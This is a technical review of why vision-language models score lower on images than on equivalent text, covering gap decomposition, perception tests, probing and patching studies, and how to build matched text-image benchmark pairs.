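A score gap on rendered text doesn't show how well a model follows the lines of a drawing, so researchers need a way to separate perception failures from reasoning failures on the drawings themselves. A common approach is to have the model write down what an image shows and then solve the problem from that description. If it does well from the description but badly from the image, it can evidently extract the image's content but fails to use it when answering directly.

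### Dividing the gap in two

Let *A* stand for a model's accuracy on one version of the problems. The text–image gap is then the sum of two differences:

$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} = (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{extracted}}) + (A_{\text{extracted}} - A_{\text{image}})$$

The difference in the first bracket can be called the *extraction loss*, which is what the model loses when its own transcript replaces the researchers' text. The other difference, the *direct-use loss*, is what the model loses when it answers from the image instead of the transcript.

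Lau and colleagues call the extraction loss the "perception-control gap". They call the remaining loss the "reasoning-access gap", because they think the model has read the problem but can't apply its reasoning to it. The equation doesn't support either name. The extracted-text score cancels out, so the sum would be correct even if the transcripts were nonsense.

### Printed mathematics problems

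Lau and colleagues applied the method to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using images of rendered text. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, and the two losses in points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Text | Extracted text | Image | Extraction loss | Direct-use loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
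| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

Almost the whole gap is direct-use loss. The models transcribed 90% to 97% of the problems correctly, so they could read most of the images when asked to.

Another of their figures is less persuasive. Of the 144 problems that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong from images, it had transcribed 133 (92%) correctly. But it transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its errors would fall on correctly transcribed problems whatever caused them. It also got about 122 problems wrong from typed text, where there was no image to misread. It is more useful to compare its error rate from images on the problems it had transcribed correctly (27.5%) with its error rate on all the typed problems (24.5%). The difference still supports their conclusion, but by a much smaller margin than the 92% suggests.

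Some errors are hard to call failures of reasoning. One problem asks what power of 4 equals 8. Given the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly worked out that the exponent is 3/2 but gave its final answer as 4 to the power 3/2.

The direct-use loss also depends on how the image looks. When Lau and colleagues forced the same problems into square images, the loss rose from 7.5 to 10.9 points for InternVL3.5-1B and by 1.2 and 1.4 points for the two larger Qwen models, but hardly changed for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The mathematics was the same, so the increases probably reflect poorer reading. A model may read less accurately when solving a problem than when only transcribing it, and the calculation would then count its misreadings as reasoning failures.

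The TIGER training method takes problems that a model solves only as text, presents them as images, and rewards the model for correct answers. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 82.4%, while the number of problems the model transcribed correctly stayed at 484. But training on the same problems as typed text raised the image score to 79.3%, so most of the gain came from getting better at mathematics in general. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, training on typed problems added 6.0 points and training on images added 18.9, which is better evidence of a difficulty specific to images.

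More recent models still show a gap. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Gemma 4 31B scored 76.1% from text and 66.0% from images, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% and 77.8%. Lau and colleagues give only the text and image scores for these models, which isn't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from perception and how much from reasoning.

### Maximum flow and physics

Two years earlier, Fu and colleagues had collected the same three scores for drawings when they tested IsoScratchPad, their method in which a model describes an image and then answers from its own description. They presented the method as a way to improve scores, but their results can be divided in the same way.

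| Task and model | Text | Extracted text | Image | Extraction loss | Direct-use loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, GPT-4 Turbo | 56.3 | 52.3 | 36.7 | 4.0 | 15.6 |
| Maximum flow, Claude 3 Opus | 73.4 | 22.7 | 12.5 | 50.7 | 10.2 |
| Maximum flow, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 19.5 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Physics, GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| Physics, Claude 3 Opus | 89.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
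| Physics, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 69.3 | 76.0 | 61.3 | −6.7 | 14.7 |

On maximum flow, GPT-4 Turbo seems to have described the graphs well enough to solve most of the problems it could solve from the researchers' text. Its accuracy fell far more when it answered directly from the drawing. Claude 3 Opus lost most of its accuracy in writing the description.

Claude's direct-use loss was smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's in percentage points, but Claude had little accuracy to lose because it solved only 22.7% of the problems from its own descriptions. Working from the image, Claude lost 45% of its extracted-text score and GPT-4 Turbo lost 30%, so the smaller point loss doesn't show that Claude was better at using an image directly. When models have very different extracted-text scores, it helps to compare proportional losses as well as point losses.

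### What the two losses mix together

The extraction loss depends on which text the researchers chose. The maximum-flow scores in the table use the story version. Using the adjacency matrix instead lowers GPT-4 Turbo's extraction loss from 4.0 points to −19.5, because the model scored only 32.8% from that text. The drawings and the model's descriptions of them are the same in both calculations. Claude's extraction loss falls from 50.7 to 33.6 points with the matrix.

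Errors in hidden preprocessing therefore count as failures of perception. If the model mistraces edges that the story and the matrix already list, the extraction loss rises, whether tracing is perception or the first step of the solution. Rendered text avoids this problem because the transcript only has to reproduce the characters.

A transcript can also contain reasoning. Gemini answered five more of the 75 physics questions from its own descriptions than from a researcher's. The difference could be chance, but Gemini may also have done part of the reasoning while describing the figure. If its description of the magnets noted that one pair was closer together, the answer would be nearly complete. Fu and colleagues had rejected GPT-4's descriptions as a source of text versions for this reason, but IsoScratchPad allows the same kind of reasoning. Such reasoning lowers the extraction loss and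 raises the direct-use loss by the same amount.

Writing a transcript also gives the model an extra round of computation. A fair control would have the model rewrite the typed problem and then answer from the rewritten version. In a related test, Lau and colleagues prompted models to describe the image and solve the problem in one answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 12 points, but the other three models changed by less than half a point. For those three, extra writing alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit of a separate transcript, although models asked to describe an image "in detail" may not copy its words exactly.

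Finally, the result depends on which change comes first. Researchers can keep the image and add the correct text instead of replacing the image with a transcript. When Lau and colleagues added the text, InternVL3.5-1B's score rose from 37.3% to 43.2%, closing 5.9 points of the 7.8-point gap. This could suggest that most of the gap came from misreading, but under the transcript method misreading accounts for only 0.3 points. Across the four models, adding the text recovered between 2.2 and 5.9 points, while the extraction loss was never above 0.3.

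Neither estimate isolates perception. The added text corrects any misreadings, but it also lets the model work from text instead of the image. All four models scored lower with the text and image together than with the text alone, so the image seems to have reduced their accuracy even when they had the correct text.

### Testing perception by itself

A more direct approach is to ask about the contents of an image without posing a problem. *Do You See Me* (2025) pairs reasoning questions with perception questions about the visual elements they depend on. In several cases, models answered the reasoning question correctly but failed the matching perception question. Human reviewers found perception errors in 29.0% of the responses in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, gave a correct final answer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model perceived the image correctly,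 and comparisons of accuracy miss these errors.

*Compose and Fuse* combines a perception test with very simple logic problems. A problem might give the fact that Bob is curious and the rule that curious people are purple, and the model has to work out what follows. The rules are always typed. Each fact appears as a typed sentence, as synthetic speech, or as a small diagram that links a name to an attribute, so the researchers can move facts between media without changing the logic. They used six arrangements, with 1,000 problems for each condition, and tested four open models of between 5.6 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent for three of the arrangements.

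| What the media contain | All in images | All in audio | All in text | Spread across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same decisive fact in each | 81.0 | 79.8 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| A decisive fact in one, irrelevant facts in the others | 65.3 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Three facts, all of them needed | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

The last row is the most informative. Moving two of the three facts out of the images lowered accuracy by 21 points compared with keeping all three in images. If the models' only difficulty were reading images and understanding speech, the move should have raised accuracy. Something other than perception must have gone wrong when the models had to combine facts from different media. The drop ranged from 38 points for Qwen2.5-Omni to less than 1 point for Phi-4 Multimodal.

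In the other arrangements, each medium held a different fact that was enough on its own to answer the question, a step in a chain of inferences, or a fact that led to a conflicting answer. Models did best, at 98.7%, when either medium alone was enough. Splitting a chain of inferences across the media lowered accuracy by about 7 to 13 points, depending on which medium held the final step.

*Compose and Fuse* included a separate recognition test, in which models were almost perfect at identifying which of four facts appeared anywhere in the input. The models also did substantially better when they listed all the facts before applying the rules than when they did both at once. The paper concludes that the main barrier is integration, not perception.

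That conclusion is reasonable for these diagrams, which the researchers kept simple to limit the role of perception, but it shouldn't be extended to a graph with thirty edges. The recognition test also left out Phi-4, the model most likely to have misread the diagrams. Phi-4 scored 58.8% with a single decisive fact in a diagram and 96.6% with the same fact in text. Recognising a fact among four options is also easier than reporting it unprompted. In the printed example of the two-step method, Qwen2.5-Omni listed all three facts correctly but assigned each one to the wrong medium. This didn't affect the answer because the question didn't depend on where a fact came from.

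### Supplying a correct description

Researchers can also remove perception errors by giving the model a description they know is correct. *Lost in Perception* (2026) did this for physics and geometry problems, using captions written by people. With the captions, Llama 4 Maverick solved 7.0% of the physics problems it had failed with the raw image, the lowest share of any model tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61.0%, the highest.

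A low recovery rate does not show that a model saw the images well, because it may have misread an image and also been unable to solve the problem. Suppose that a model reads 60 of 100 images correctly and can solve 50 of the problems when it has the right content, and that the two abilities are independent. The problems then divide as follows:

| | Could solve the problem | Could not |
|---|---|---|
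| Read the image correctly | 30 | 30 |
| Misread the image | 20 | 20 |

The model fails on 70 problems and misreads 40 of them, or 57%. A correct description rescues only 20, for a recovery rate of 29%, because the model could not have solved the other 20 even if it had read them correctly. The recovery rate therefore measures how much better perception would help this model, rather than how often it misreads. A model with stronger reasoning would recover more problems even if it misread the same images, so *Lost in Perception* interprets the high recovery rates as a sign of stronger reasoning.

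The same study found that different kinds of perception error led to nearly identical patterns of reasoning error, and inferred that misreadings of every kind carry through to the reasoning. The patterns would also look the same if the models made their usual reasoning mistakes whether or not they had misread the image. Comparing these patterns with the mistakes models make when given a correct caption would help distinguish the two explanations.

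Some of the recovery could also come from captions that include part of the solution, such as which forces act on a block.

### Labelling the errors

Researchers can also read a model's working and decide where it went wrong, instead of changing the input. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures, to perception. Such percentages depend on the error categories used and on how labellers handle working that contains several errors.

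Studies categorize errors differently. *MMErroR* (2026), which tests whether models can diagnose faulty reasoning, separates perception errors from misused knowledge, misunderstood questions and invalid inferences. A study that used only two labels, perception and reasoning, would probably count misused knowledge as a reasoning error. *MMErroR* also counts misjudged spatial relations and misread diagrams as perception errors, so a mistake in tracing an edge would be a perception error even if tracing it took several steps.

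Labelling by machine is cheaper but can be less reliable. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) includes a prompt for finding perception errors with a language model. The prompt contains the question, the response and the correct answer, but no image. A model given only these can't check whether the response describes the image correctly, and may have to guess the cause of the error from the wrong answer.

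Even a labeller with the image can't always tell when the error arose. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims about an image at different points in its reasoning. The model's accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, eventually approaching the 50% expected from guessing. A false statement about the image late in a solution may therefore concern something the model saw correctly at the start. The label "perception error" covers both these late errors and misreadings at the start, though a sharper image might fix only the misreadings.

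### Abstract puzzles in two stages

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods to find out why models do badly on visual puzzles like those in ARC. They argue that the models fail mainly because of errors in perception, although people often treat such puzzles as tests of reasoning.

In the first stage, a model describes each image separately, prompted to focus on features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Because it never sees two images together at this stage, its descriptions can't include the rule that connects them. In the second stage, a model receives the descriptions and the original images and solves the puzzle.

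The researchers used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has small coloured grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of line drawings and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which collections of objects make a board light up and predicts what will happen with a new collection. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when one model did both stages.

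| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute the gains solely to better perception, arguing that the descriptions don't make the rule any easier to find. The model receives the content as text and gets an extra round of computation, either of which could help even a model that had seen the images correctly. The prompt also specifies which features to describe, and choosing the relevant features is part of solving an abstract puzzle.

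A second experiment gives better evidence. On ACRE, replacing LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions with GPT-4o's raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 34.5% to 82.5%. The format, the number of stages and the model solving the puzzle all stayed the same, so the 48-point gain must come from the descriptions. GPT-4o described one image at a time, so it could hardly have revealed the rule. LLaVA-1.5's poor perception of the images was clearly its main limitation on these puzzles. GPT-4o alone scored 93.0%, which leaves at most 10.5 points for any advantage in reasoning. Both models are old, and the researchers ran this test on only one set of puzzles.

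They also labelled errors by hand in samples of 50 puzzles each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO, assigning each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Adding up the three samples gives these totals:

| Errors | Images only | Images and own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 103 | 62 |
| Reasoning | 17 | 34 |
| Total | 120 | 96 |

With images only, perception accounts for 86% of the errors. But the descriptions removed 41 perception errors and only 24 errors in total, because the number of reasoning errors doubled. When a model misreads a puzzle, labelling only the earliest error doesn't show whether it could have found the rule. Some of the 103 misread puzzles must have been too hard for the models both to read and to reason about, like the 20 in the bottom right of the invented example. The labels therefore overstate how many puzzles better vision alone would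 solve.

### One result with three explanations

Models usually do better when they first put an image into words and then solve the problem. Fu and colleagues found this in all 12 of their comparisons, across four tasks and three models. Lau and colleagues found it for all four models with both image shapes, and Wang and colleagues found it on all three sets of puzzles. *Compose and Fuse* reports the same for its simple diagrams. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, however, GPT-5.2 did much worse on word problems when it worked from its own transcripts than when it worked from the pictures.

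The papers differ more in their explanations than in their results. Wang and colleagues conclude from the improvement that perception was the problem, while Lau and colleagues conclude that the model perceived adequately but couldn't reason from what it had read. *Compose and Fuse* attributes the improvement to the difficulty of recognising and reasoning in a single pass. Each explanation may be right for the images studied, since printed words, line drawings and labelled diagrams differ in how hard they are to see.

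The improvement alone can't show which explanation applies, but checking the transcripts for errors can help. Lau and colleagues have the stronger case against a perception failure because they compared each transcript with the original problem. Researchers could do the same for drawn graphs by comparing the edges in a model's description with the true edge list. They could then take only the graphs that the model described perfectly and compare its accuracy from the descriptions with its accuracy from the drawings. If it still did much worse from the drawings, the reason probably wouldn't be that it couldn't make out the lines, although it might have traced them less carefully while solving the problem.

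## Does the information survive the model's own encoding of the image?

A model can fail on a drawing because its vision encoder didn't capture an edge, or because the language model didn't use what the encoder captured. Researchers can't fully distinguish these cases from answers and transcripts, so some examine the model's *activations*, the vectors it computes while producing an answer. They often find more information there than the answers reflect, although some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

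### Resizing and patches

Shrinking an image destroys detail but can occasionally help a model recognise what the image shows. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on optical illusions that hide a large shape in a detailed scene. Models missed the shape at high resolution but recognised it after the researchers shrank the image. The smaller image can't contain anything the larger one lacked, so shrinking must have made the existing information easier to use.

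Cutting the image into patches doesn't necessarily lose information. A colour patch of 14 × 14 pixels has 588 values, and the encoder in LLaVA, an open VLM, represents each patch with 1,024 numbers. But a line that crosses ten patches enters the encoder in ten pieces, and later layers have to connect them.

### What probing and patching can establish

*Probing* means training a small classifier on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer from an activation *h* and picks the highest:

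$$\hat{y} = \arg\max\,(Wh + b)$$

If the probe does well on new images, the activations contain the answer in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model uses it.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues probed for the colour of node A in a diagram. Some probes scored almost perfectly by outputting whatever colour was in a patch, without identifying node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams with no node A, which the probe had to label as such. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) instead retrains the probe on shuffled labels. If the probe still does well, it has learned something from the training data that the activations don't encode.

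A failed probe is even harder to interpret. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" when they differ. The activation determines the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports a possible real example. In two VLMs, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, linear probes for object identity performed poorly on the vision encoder's activations but much better on activations after the projector and inside the language model. The later activations are computed from the earlier ones, so the encoder's activations must have contained the information in a form that the first probes couldn't decode.

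*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. If the model answers "cat" in a run on a picture of a dog after receiving activations from a picture of a cat, those activations can cause that answer. Unlike probing, patching therefore tests whether activations affect the output.

But patching can create a route that the model doesn't normally take. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a model an image of random noise and copied in the activations of the text tokens from a run with the real image. The model still chose the right answer at least 81.9% of the time on every task. The text tokens therefore contained enough information to answer, even on tasks where the model normally relies on the image tokens directly.

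### What the encoder's training makes easy to read

An encoder's training objective affects which details are easy to recover. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared four encoders on tasks that need little knowledge beyond the image. They read answers directly from each encoder's output, mostly by finding the most similar vectors. They then gave the same questions to a VLM built on that encoder, both with the original images and with a blank image. The encoders stayed frozen while the VLMs were trained, so each encoder produced the same output for an image whether it was tested alone or inside the VLM.

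The table shows accuracy in percent for two of them. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and CLIP from images paired with captions.

| Task | DINOv2: direct | VLM | blank image | CLIP: direct | VLM | blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two views | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match similar parts of two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
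| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Match art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Find the different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

DINOv2 scored almost 29 points higher than CLIP on point matching, while CLIP did better on art style. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, which rarely give the exact location of a corner. This may be why its output is less useful for precise matching.

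The VLMs did far worse than their own encoders, and often no better than with a blank image. The direct method still worked on activations from the projector and most of the language model's layers, so the information seems to have survived. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues also trained each component on 5,000 examples per task, changing the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, and they conclude that the main limitation is its failure to use the visual information.

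Their comparison also involves hidden preprocessing, though. In the matching tasks, the researchers gave the direct method the positions of the marked points, so it only had to compare the vectors there. The VLM had to find the dots, read the letters beside them and then compare the points. Training the language model made it attend more to those points, which suggests that finding them was part of the difficulty. Finding the dots and reading the letters may therefore account for some of the gap between the encoder and the VLM.

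### Does the projector lose information or rearrange it?

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied the projectors of three models that each start with 576 patch vectors. LLaVA keeps all 576, Qwen2.5-VL merges them into 144, and Idefics2 reduces them to 64. Each vector also becomes longer, so the total count of numbers falls to about 70% of the original in Qwen2.5-VL and about 40% in Idefics2, while in LLaVA it quadruples. LLaVA's projector therefore has room to keep all the information, though it may not.

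Li and colleagues first compared each image's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar vectors) before and after the projector. About half the neighbours stayed the same for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did for Qwen2.5-VL.

An encoding can change which points are nearest neighbours without losing information. For example, (1, 0) is closer to (0, 0) than (0, 2) is. If we triple every first coordinate, (1, 0) moves to (3, 0) and (0, 2) becomes the closer point, but dividing by three restores the original. Rearrangement can even help, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL in a search for pictures of the same bird species. A correct match appeared among the first five results 11.7% of the time before the model's projector and 26.4% after it. The figure fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2.

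In a second, more direct test for loss, Li and colleagues trained a separate network to rebuild the encoder's output from the projector's output, and measured the error for each patch. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number, and the patches showing that number were among the ten hardest to rebuild. Across a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, LLaVA and Idefics2 tended to be less accurate when the patches needed for the answer had larger errors. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

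These correlations were weak for image captions, at about −0.1 for LLaVA and −0.2 for Idefics2. Blurred or cluttered photographs might also be harder to rebuild and harder to answer questions about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error may come from the rebuilding network, and their own tests suggest it sometimes does. For LLaVA, one type of network had an average error of 0.050 and another had 0.237 on the same photographs. They used the first type for LLaVA and the second for the other two models, so the reported errors don't reliably show which projector loses the most information.

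### Arrows in drawn graphs

The study by Yoshida and colleagues is closest to the graph problems in paired benchmarks. They drew directed graphs with five nodes and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about one node or edge at a time. The model identified an edge's colour 80.6% of the time and whether the edge existed 81.2% of the time. But it got an edge's direction right only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On flowcharts, it scored 50.0% on direction.

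Yoshida and colleagues report that probes could still read the direction from the model's activations, and suggest that the model has the information but fails to use it. Their criterion for success was lenient, because a probe only had to beat chance, and they reported each layer's accuracy at its best position. If probes at 100 positions guessed randomly and independently on 200 diagrams, the best one would average about 59% accuracy. Real positions aren't independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but it matters here because accuracy on edges stayed near chance throughout the vision encoder.

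Probes on the question's text tokens give better evidence. For most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the words naming the node or edge, which selection alone wouldn't explain. Even at those words, probes for whether a path of several edges exists did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers then replaced the activations at the positions where probes had succeeded with an average activation, and did the same at an equal number of random positions for comparison. At the language model's first layer, replacing the chosen positions lowered accuracy on a node's shape by 52 points more than replacing random ones, so the model was using that information. For an edge's direction, the difference was never more than 1.8 points, but the model was already close to guessing and had almost no accuracy to lose. The evidence on whether direction is present but unused therefore has to come from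 the probes.

### One task, two sets of components

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three VLMs handle text and image versions of five tasks. In each case, they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of the model's components that accounts for more than 80% of its performance. They divided each circuit into the parts that process the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question and the final answer.

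On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. Swapping the parts that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the two circuits had little effect on performance, but swapping the parts that process the data reduced it to the level of random components. The researchers conclude that the gap comes mainly from how the models process the data.

That result shows where the two versions diverge, but even a perfect model would probably need different components to read words and visual tokens. The text and image in a pair also aren't always equally explicit. One text version gives an athlete's name while the image shows the athlete's face, and another lists the colours of four objects from left to right. Only the arithmetic problems use nearly the same characters in both versions. Qwen2-VL-7B still scored 99.2% on them from text and 67.6% from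 images, so differences in explicitness can't explain every gap.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the activations of image tokens gradually become more like those of the matching text, but only in later layers. By then, the model has already passed much of the information on to other tokens. So they ran each image twice, copying its activations from a later layer into an earlier one on the second run. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap. The copied activations came from the same image, so they could only make existing information available sooner or in a better form.

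The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best for each model and task. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain at judging the mood of a scene also accounts for about a quarter of the total. Doing the same with text usually helped less, which is evidence that the gain didn't come from extra computation alone. The method added 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs.

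*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues) offers a related explanation for questions about people and places. Given a picture, the model must first identify who or what is in it and then recall a fact about it, whereas the text version already gives the name.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, also argue that models use image tokens late. In the small model PaliGemma-3B, they copied activations from early layers into late ones. The output hardly changed when they did this for image tokens (a divergence of 0.20) and changed completely when they did it for text tokens (34.23). They infer that image tokens change little from layer to layer. But the output would also stay the same if the late layers no longer used the image tokens. The text tokens include the last one, from which the model produces its answer, so replacing them was bound to change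 the output more. Replacing the image tokens with noise at the same layers would show whether the model still used them.

### Do the two halves fit together?

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that many failures arise because vision and language models organise concepts differently. They prove that a single linear map can turn the vision vector for every concept into its language vector exactly when every linear relation among the vision vectors also holds among the language vectors. For example, if the vision vector for "zebra" equals the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the same must be true of the language vectors.

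Gideoni and colleagues tested this with 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", using photographs for each concept. Text models placed the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, while no vision model reached 45%. They conclude that no suitable linear map exists, and that larger models won't fix this because the mismatch comes from the data.

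The analogies don't establish this for a projector, which maps vision to language. The theorem requires relations in vision to hold in language, but in the test, some relations in language were missing from vision. In the paper's example, one representation gives four concepts the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). Dropping the second coordinate turns the pairs into the single numbers, but no linear map does the reverse. A projector could similarly match language by discarding visual detail.

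Their other main finding is that a VLM can fail to recognise a concept that both its vision model and its language model know, if the concept was missing from the paired data used to join them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that models can reason only about visual things that correspond to concepts they have in language, even when their activations contain the necessary detail.

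### Lost or unused?

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. A probe tests whether one property survives, while rebuilding the encoder's output tests whether all the information does. A projector could lose the thin strokes of a digit and still preserve which of two objects is closer. This could explain why Fu, Bonnen and colleagues found little loss after the projector while Li and colleagues found some.

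The models also differ. Idefics2 compresses its visual tokens far more than LLaVA does, and Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was updated during the VLM's training, while LLaVA's stayed frozen. Most of the studies use open models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for the strongest current ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) does include encoders from Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Its probes recovered counts and local structure well, but rarely recovered complete answers on two of the tasks. The probes used an average over all the patches, which can obscure where things are, so the missing information may still have been in the individual patches.

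The case that models encode information but fail to use it is strongest for objects and large, simple marks. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved several families of models without further training by highlighting image regions that the models' deeper layers had already picked out. It remains plausible that the encoder or projector loses information about small print and fine lines. None of these studies tested a drawing as crowded as one with thirty edges.

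A paired benchmark can therefore be fair even if the language model receives less information from the image than from the text. Let *X* be a legible drawing, *Z* the visual tokens a model makes from it, and *Y* the answer. The drawing may determine the answer while the tokens don't:

$$H(Y \mid X) = 0, \qquad H(Y \mid Z) > 0$$

If the encoder drops the arrowheads, no language model could recover them from *Z*, however well it reasons. This loss is a limitation of the VLM rather than a flaw in the text-image pair, so a comparison of text and image scores should count it.

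Resizing can be a flaw in the benchmark or in the system being tested, depending on where it happens. If the researchers save sheet music at a size where neighbouring notes merge, the image no longer contains the answer and the text-image pair is flawed. If they supply a legible page and the model's own software shrinks it until the notes merge, the pair is valid and the system lost the information.

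## How can a truly equivalent pair be built and checked?

Researchers can avoid most of the faults described so far by building pairs in nine steps. The ten-edge maximum-flow graph from IsoBench is a useful example because its drawing leaves much more to work out than its matrix does.

### 1. Generate both versions from one structure

A program should store each problem as data and generate both the text and the image from it. For the graph, the data are five node numbers and ten directed edges with their capacities. Nobody then has to write the text from the picture and risk adding a conclusion or leaving out a detail that seemed irrelevant.

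*TRAVLR* (Chow, Tan and Kan, 2021) took this approach, though the models it tested are now obsolete. Each scene is a list of objects with a colour, a shape and a position on a 6 × 6 grid. A program draws the scene and writes a caption, such as "There is a red circle at A 1, a blue square at B 2". The model then judges whether a statement about the scene is true, for instance that the red circle is to the right of the blue square.

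Neither version states that relation, but the caption gives every object's name and coordinates, while a viewer has to recognise the shapes and judge where they are. Generating both versions from one scene therefore gives them the same content, but the caption makes more of it explicit. Which version was easier, and by how much, also depended on the model. On counting problems, ALBEF scored 99.6 out of 100 from captions and 59.2 from images, while LXMERT scored 60.0 from captions and 82.9 from images. Chow and colleagues attribute LXMERT's poor results with captions to its training, which didn't start from an existing language model.

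Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, started from the images instead. Their benchmark, CrossMath, uses grids of intersecting equations with missing numbers, laid out like a crossword. They took screenshots from a puzzle website and rebuilt each grid as a table in Markdown, a plain-text format. Cell colours distinguished given numbers, blanks and operators, and Qwen3-VL-Max read the cropped cells. The researchers then used rules to correct likely errors, such as a 1 read as the letter l, and people checked every table. The website's code already contained the equations and answers, so the researchers might have been able to generate the tables directly from it.

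### 2. State the question and show that each version answers it

Two versions of a problem can both contain enough information to answer one question but not another, so researchers have to specify the question before they can check the pair. For the graph, the question is how much can flow from node 0 to node 4.

A solver can confirm that the underlying problem has exactly one answer. In the supplement to *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang (2026) describes 150 algebra puzzles and a check that only one set of values satisfies each puzzle's clues. The CrossMath solver repeatedly looks for equations with two of the three numbers known and fills in the third. If it completes the grid this way, the solution is unique because every number is forced.

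These checks show that the data determine the answer, but the picture may still omit some of the data or show them too small to read. The round-trip test in step 6 therefore checks whether the solver reaches the same answer from what a reader can recover from each version.

The answer should also be equally easy to express and mark in both versions. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes 100 puzzles with images, and for 57 of them the accepted answer also contains an image, such as a completed grid or a drawn path. The benchmark compares responses with a text answer, which may not fully specify what the solver should have drawn. Using a number or a choice from a list as the answer avoids this problem.

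### 3. Match the precision

A text can give a number to any number of digits, but the precision of a plot depends on its size. Suppose an axis covers a range *R* in *W* pixels, and a reader can locate a point to within *p* pixels either way. The reader then knows the value to within *pR*/*W* either way. Rounding a number to the nearest multiple of *s* leaves an error of up to *s*/2 either way, so the two versions are equally precise when

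$$s = \frac{2pR}{W}$$

The function with three breakpoints in IsoBench runs from *x* = −14.9 to 10.95, a range of 25.85. If the plot is 500 pixels wide and a reader can locate a point to within 2 pixels either way, the rounding step *s* is about 0.2. The text version should therefore round breakpoints of −9.53, 1.47 and 5.16 to the nearest multiples of 0.2, which are −9.6, 1.4 and 5.2.

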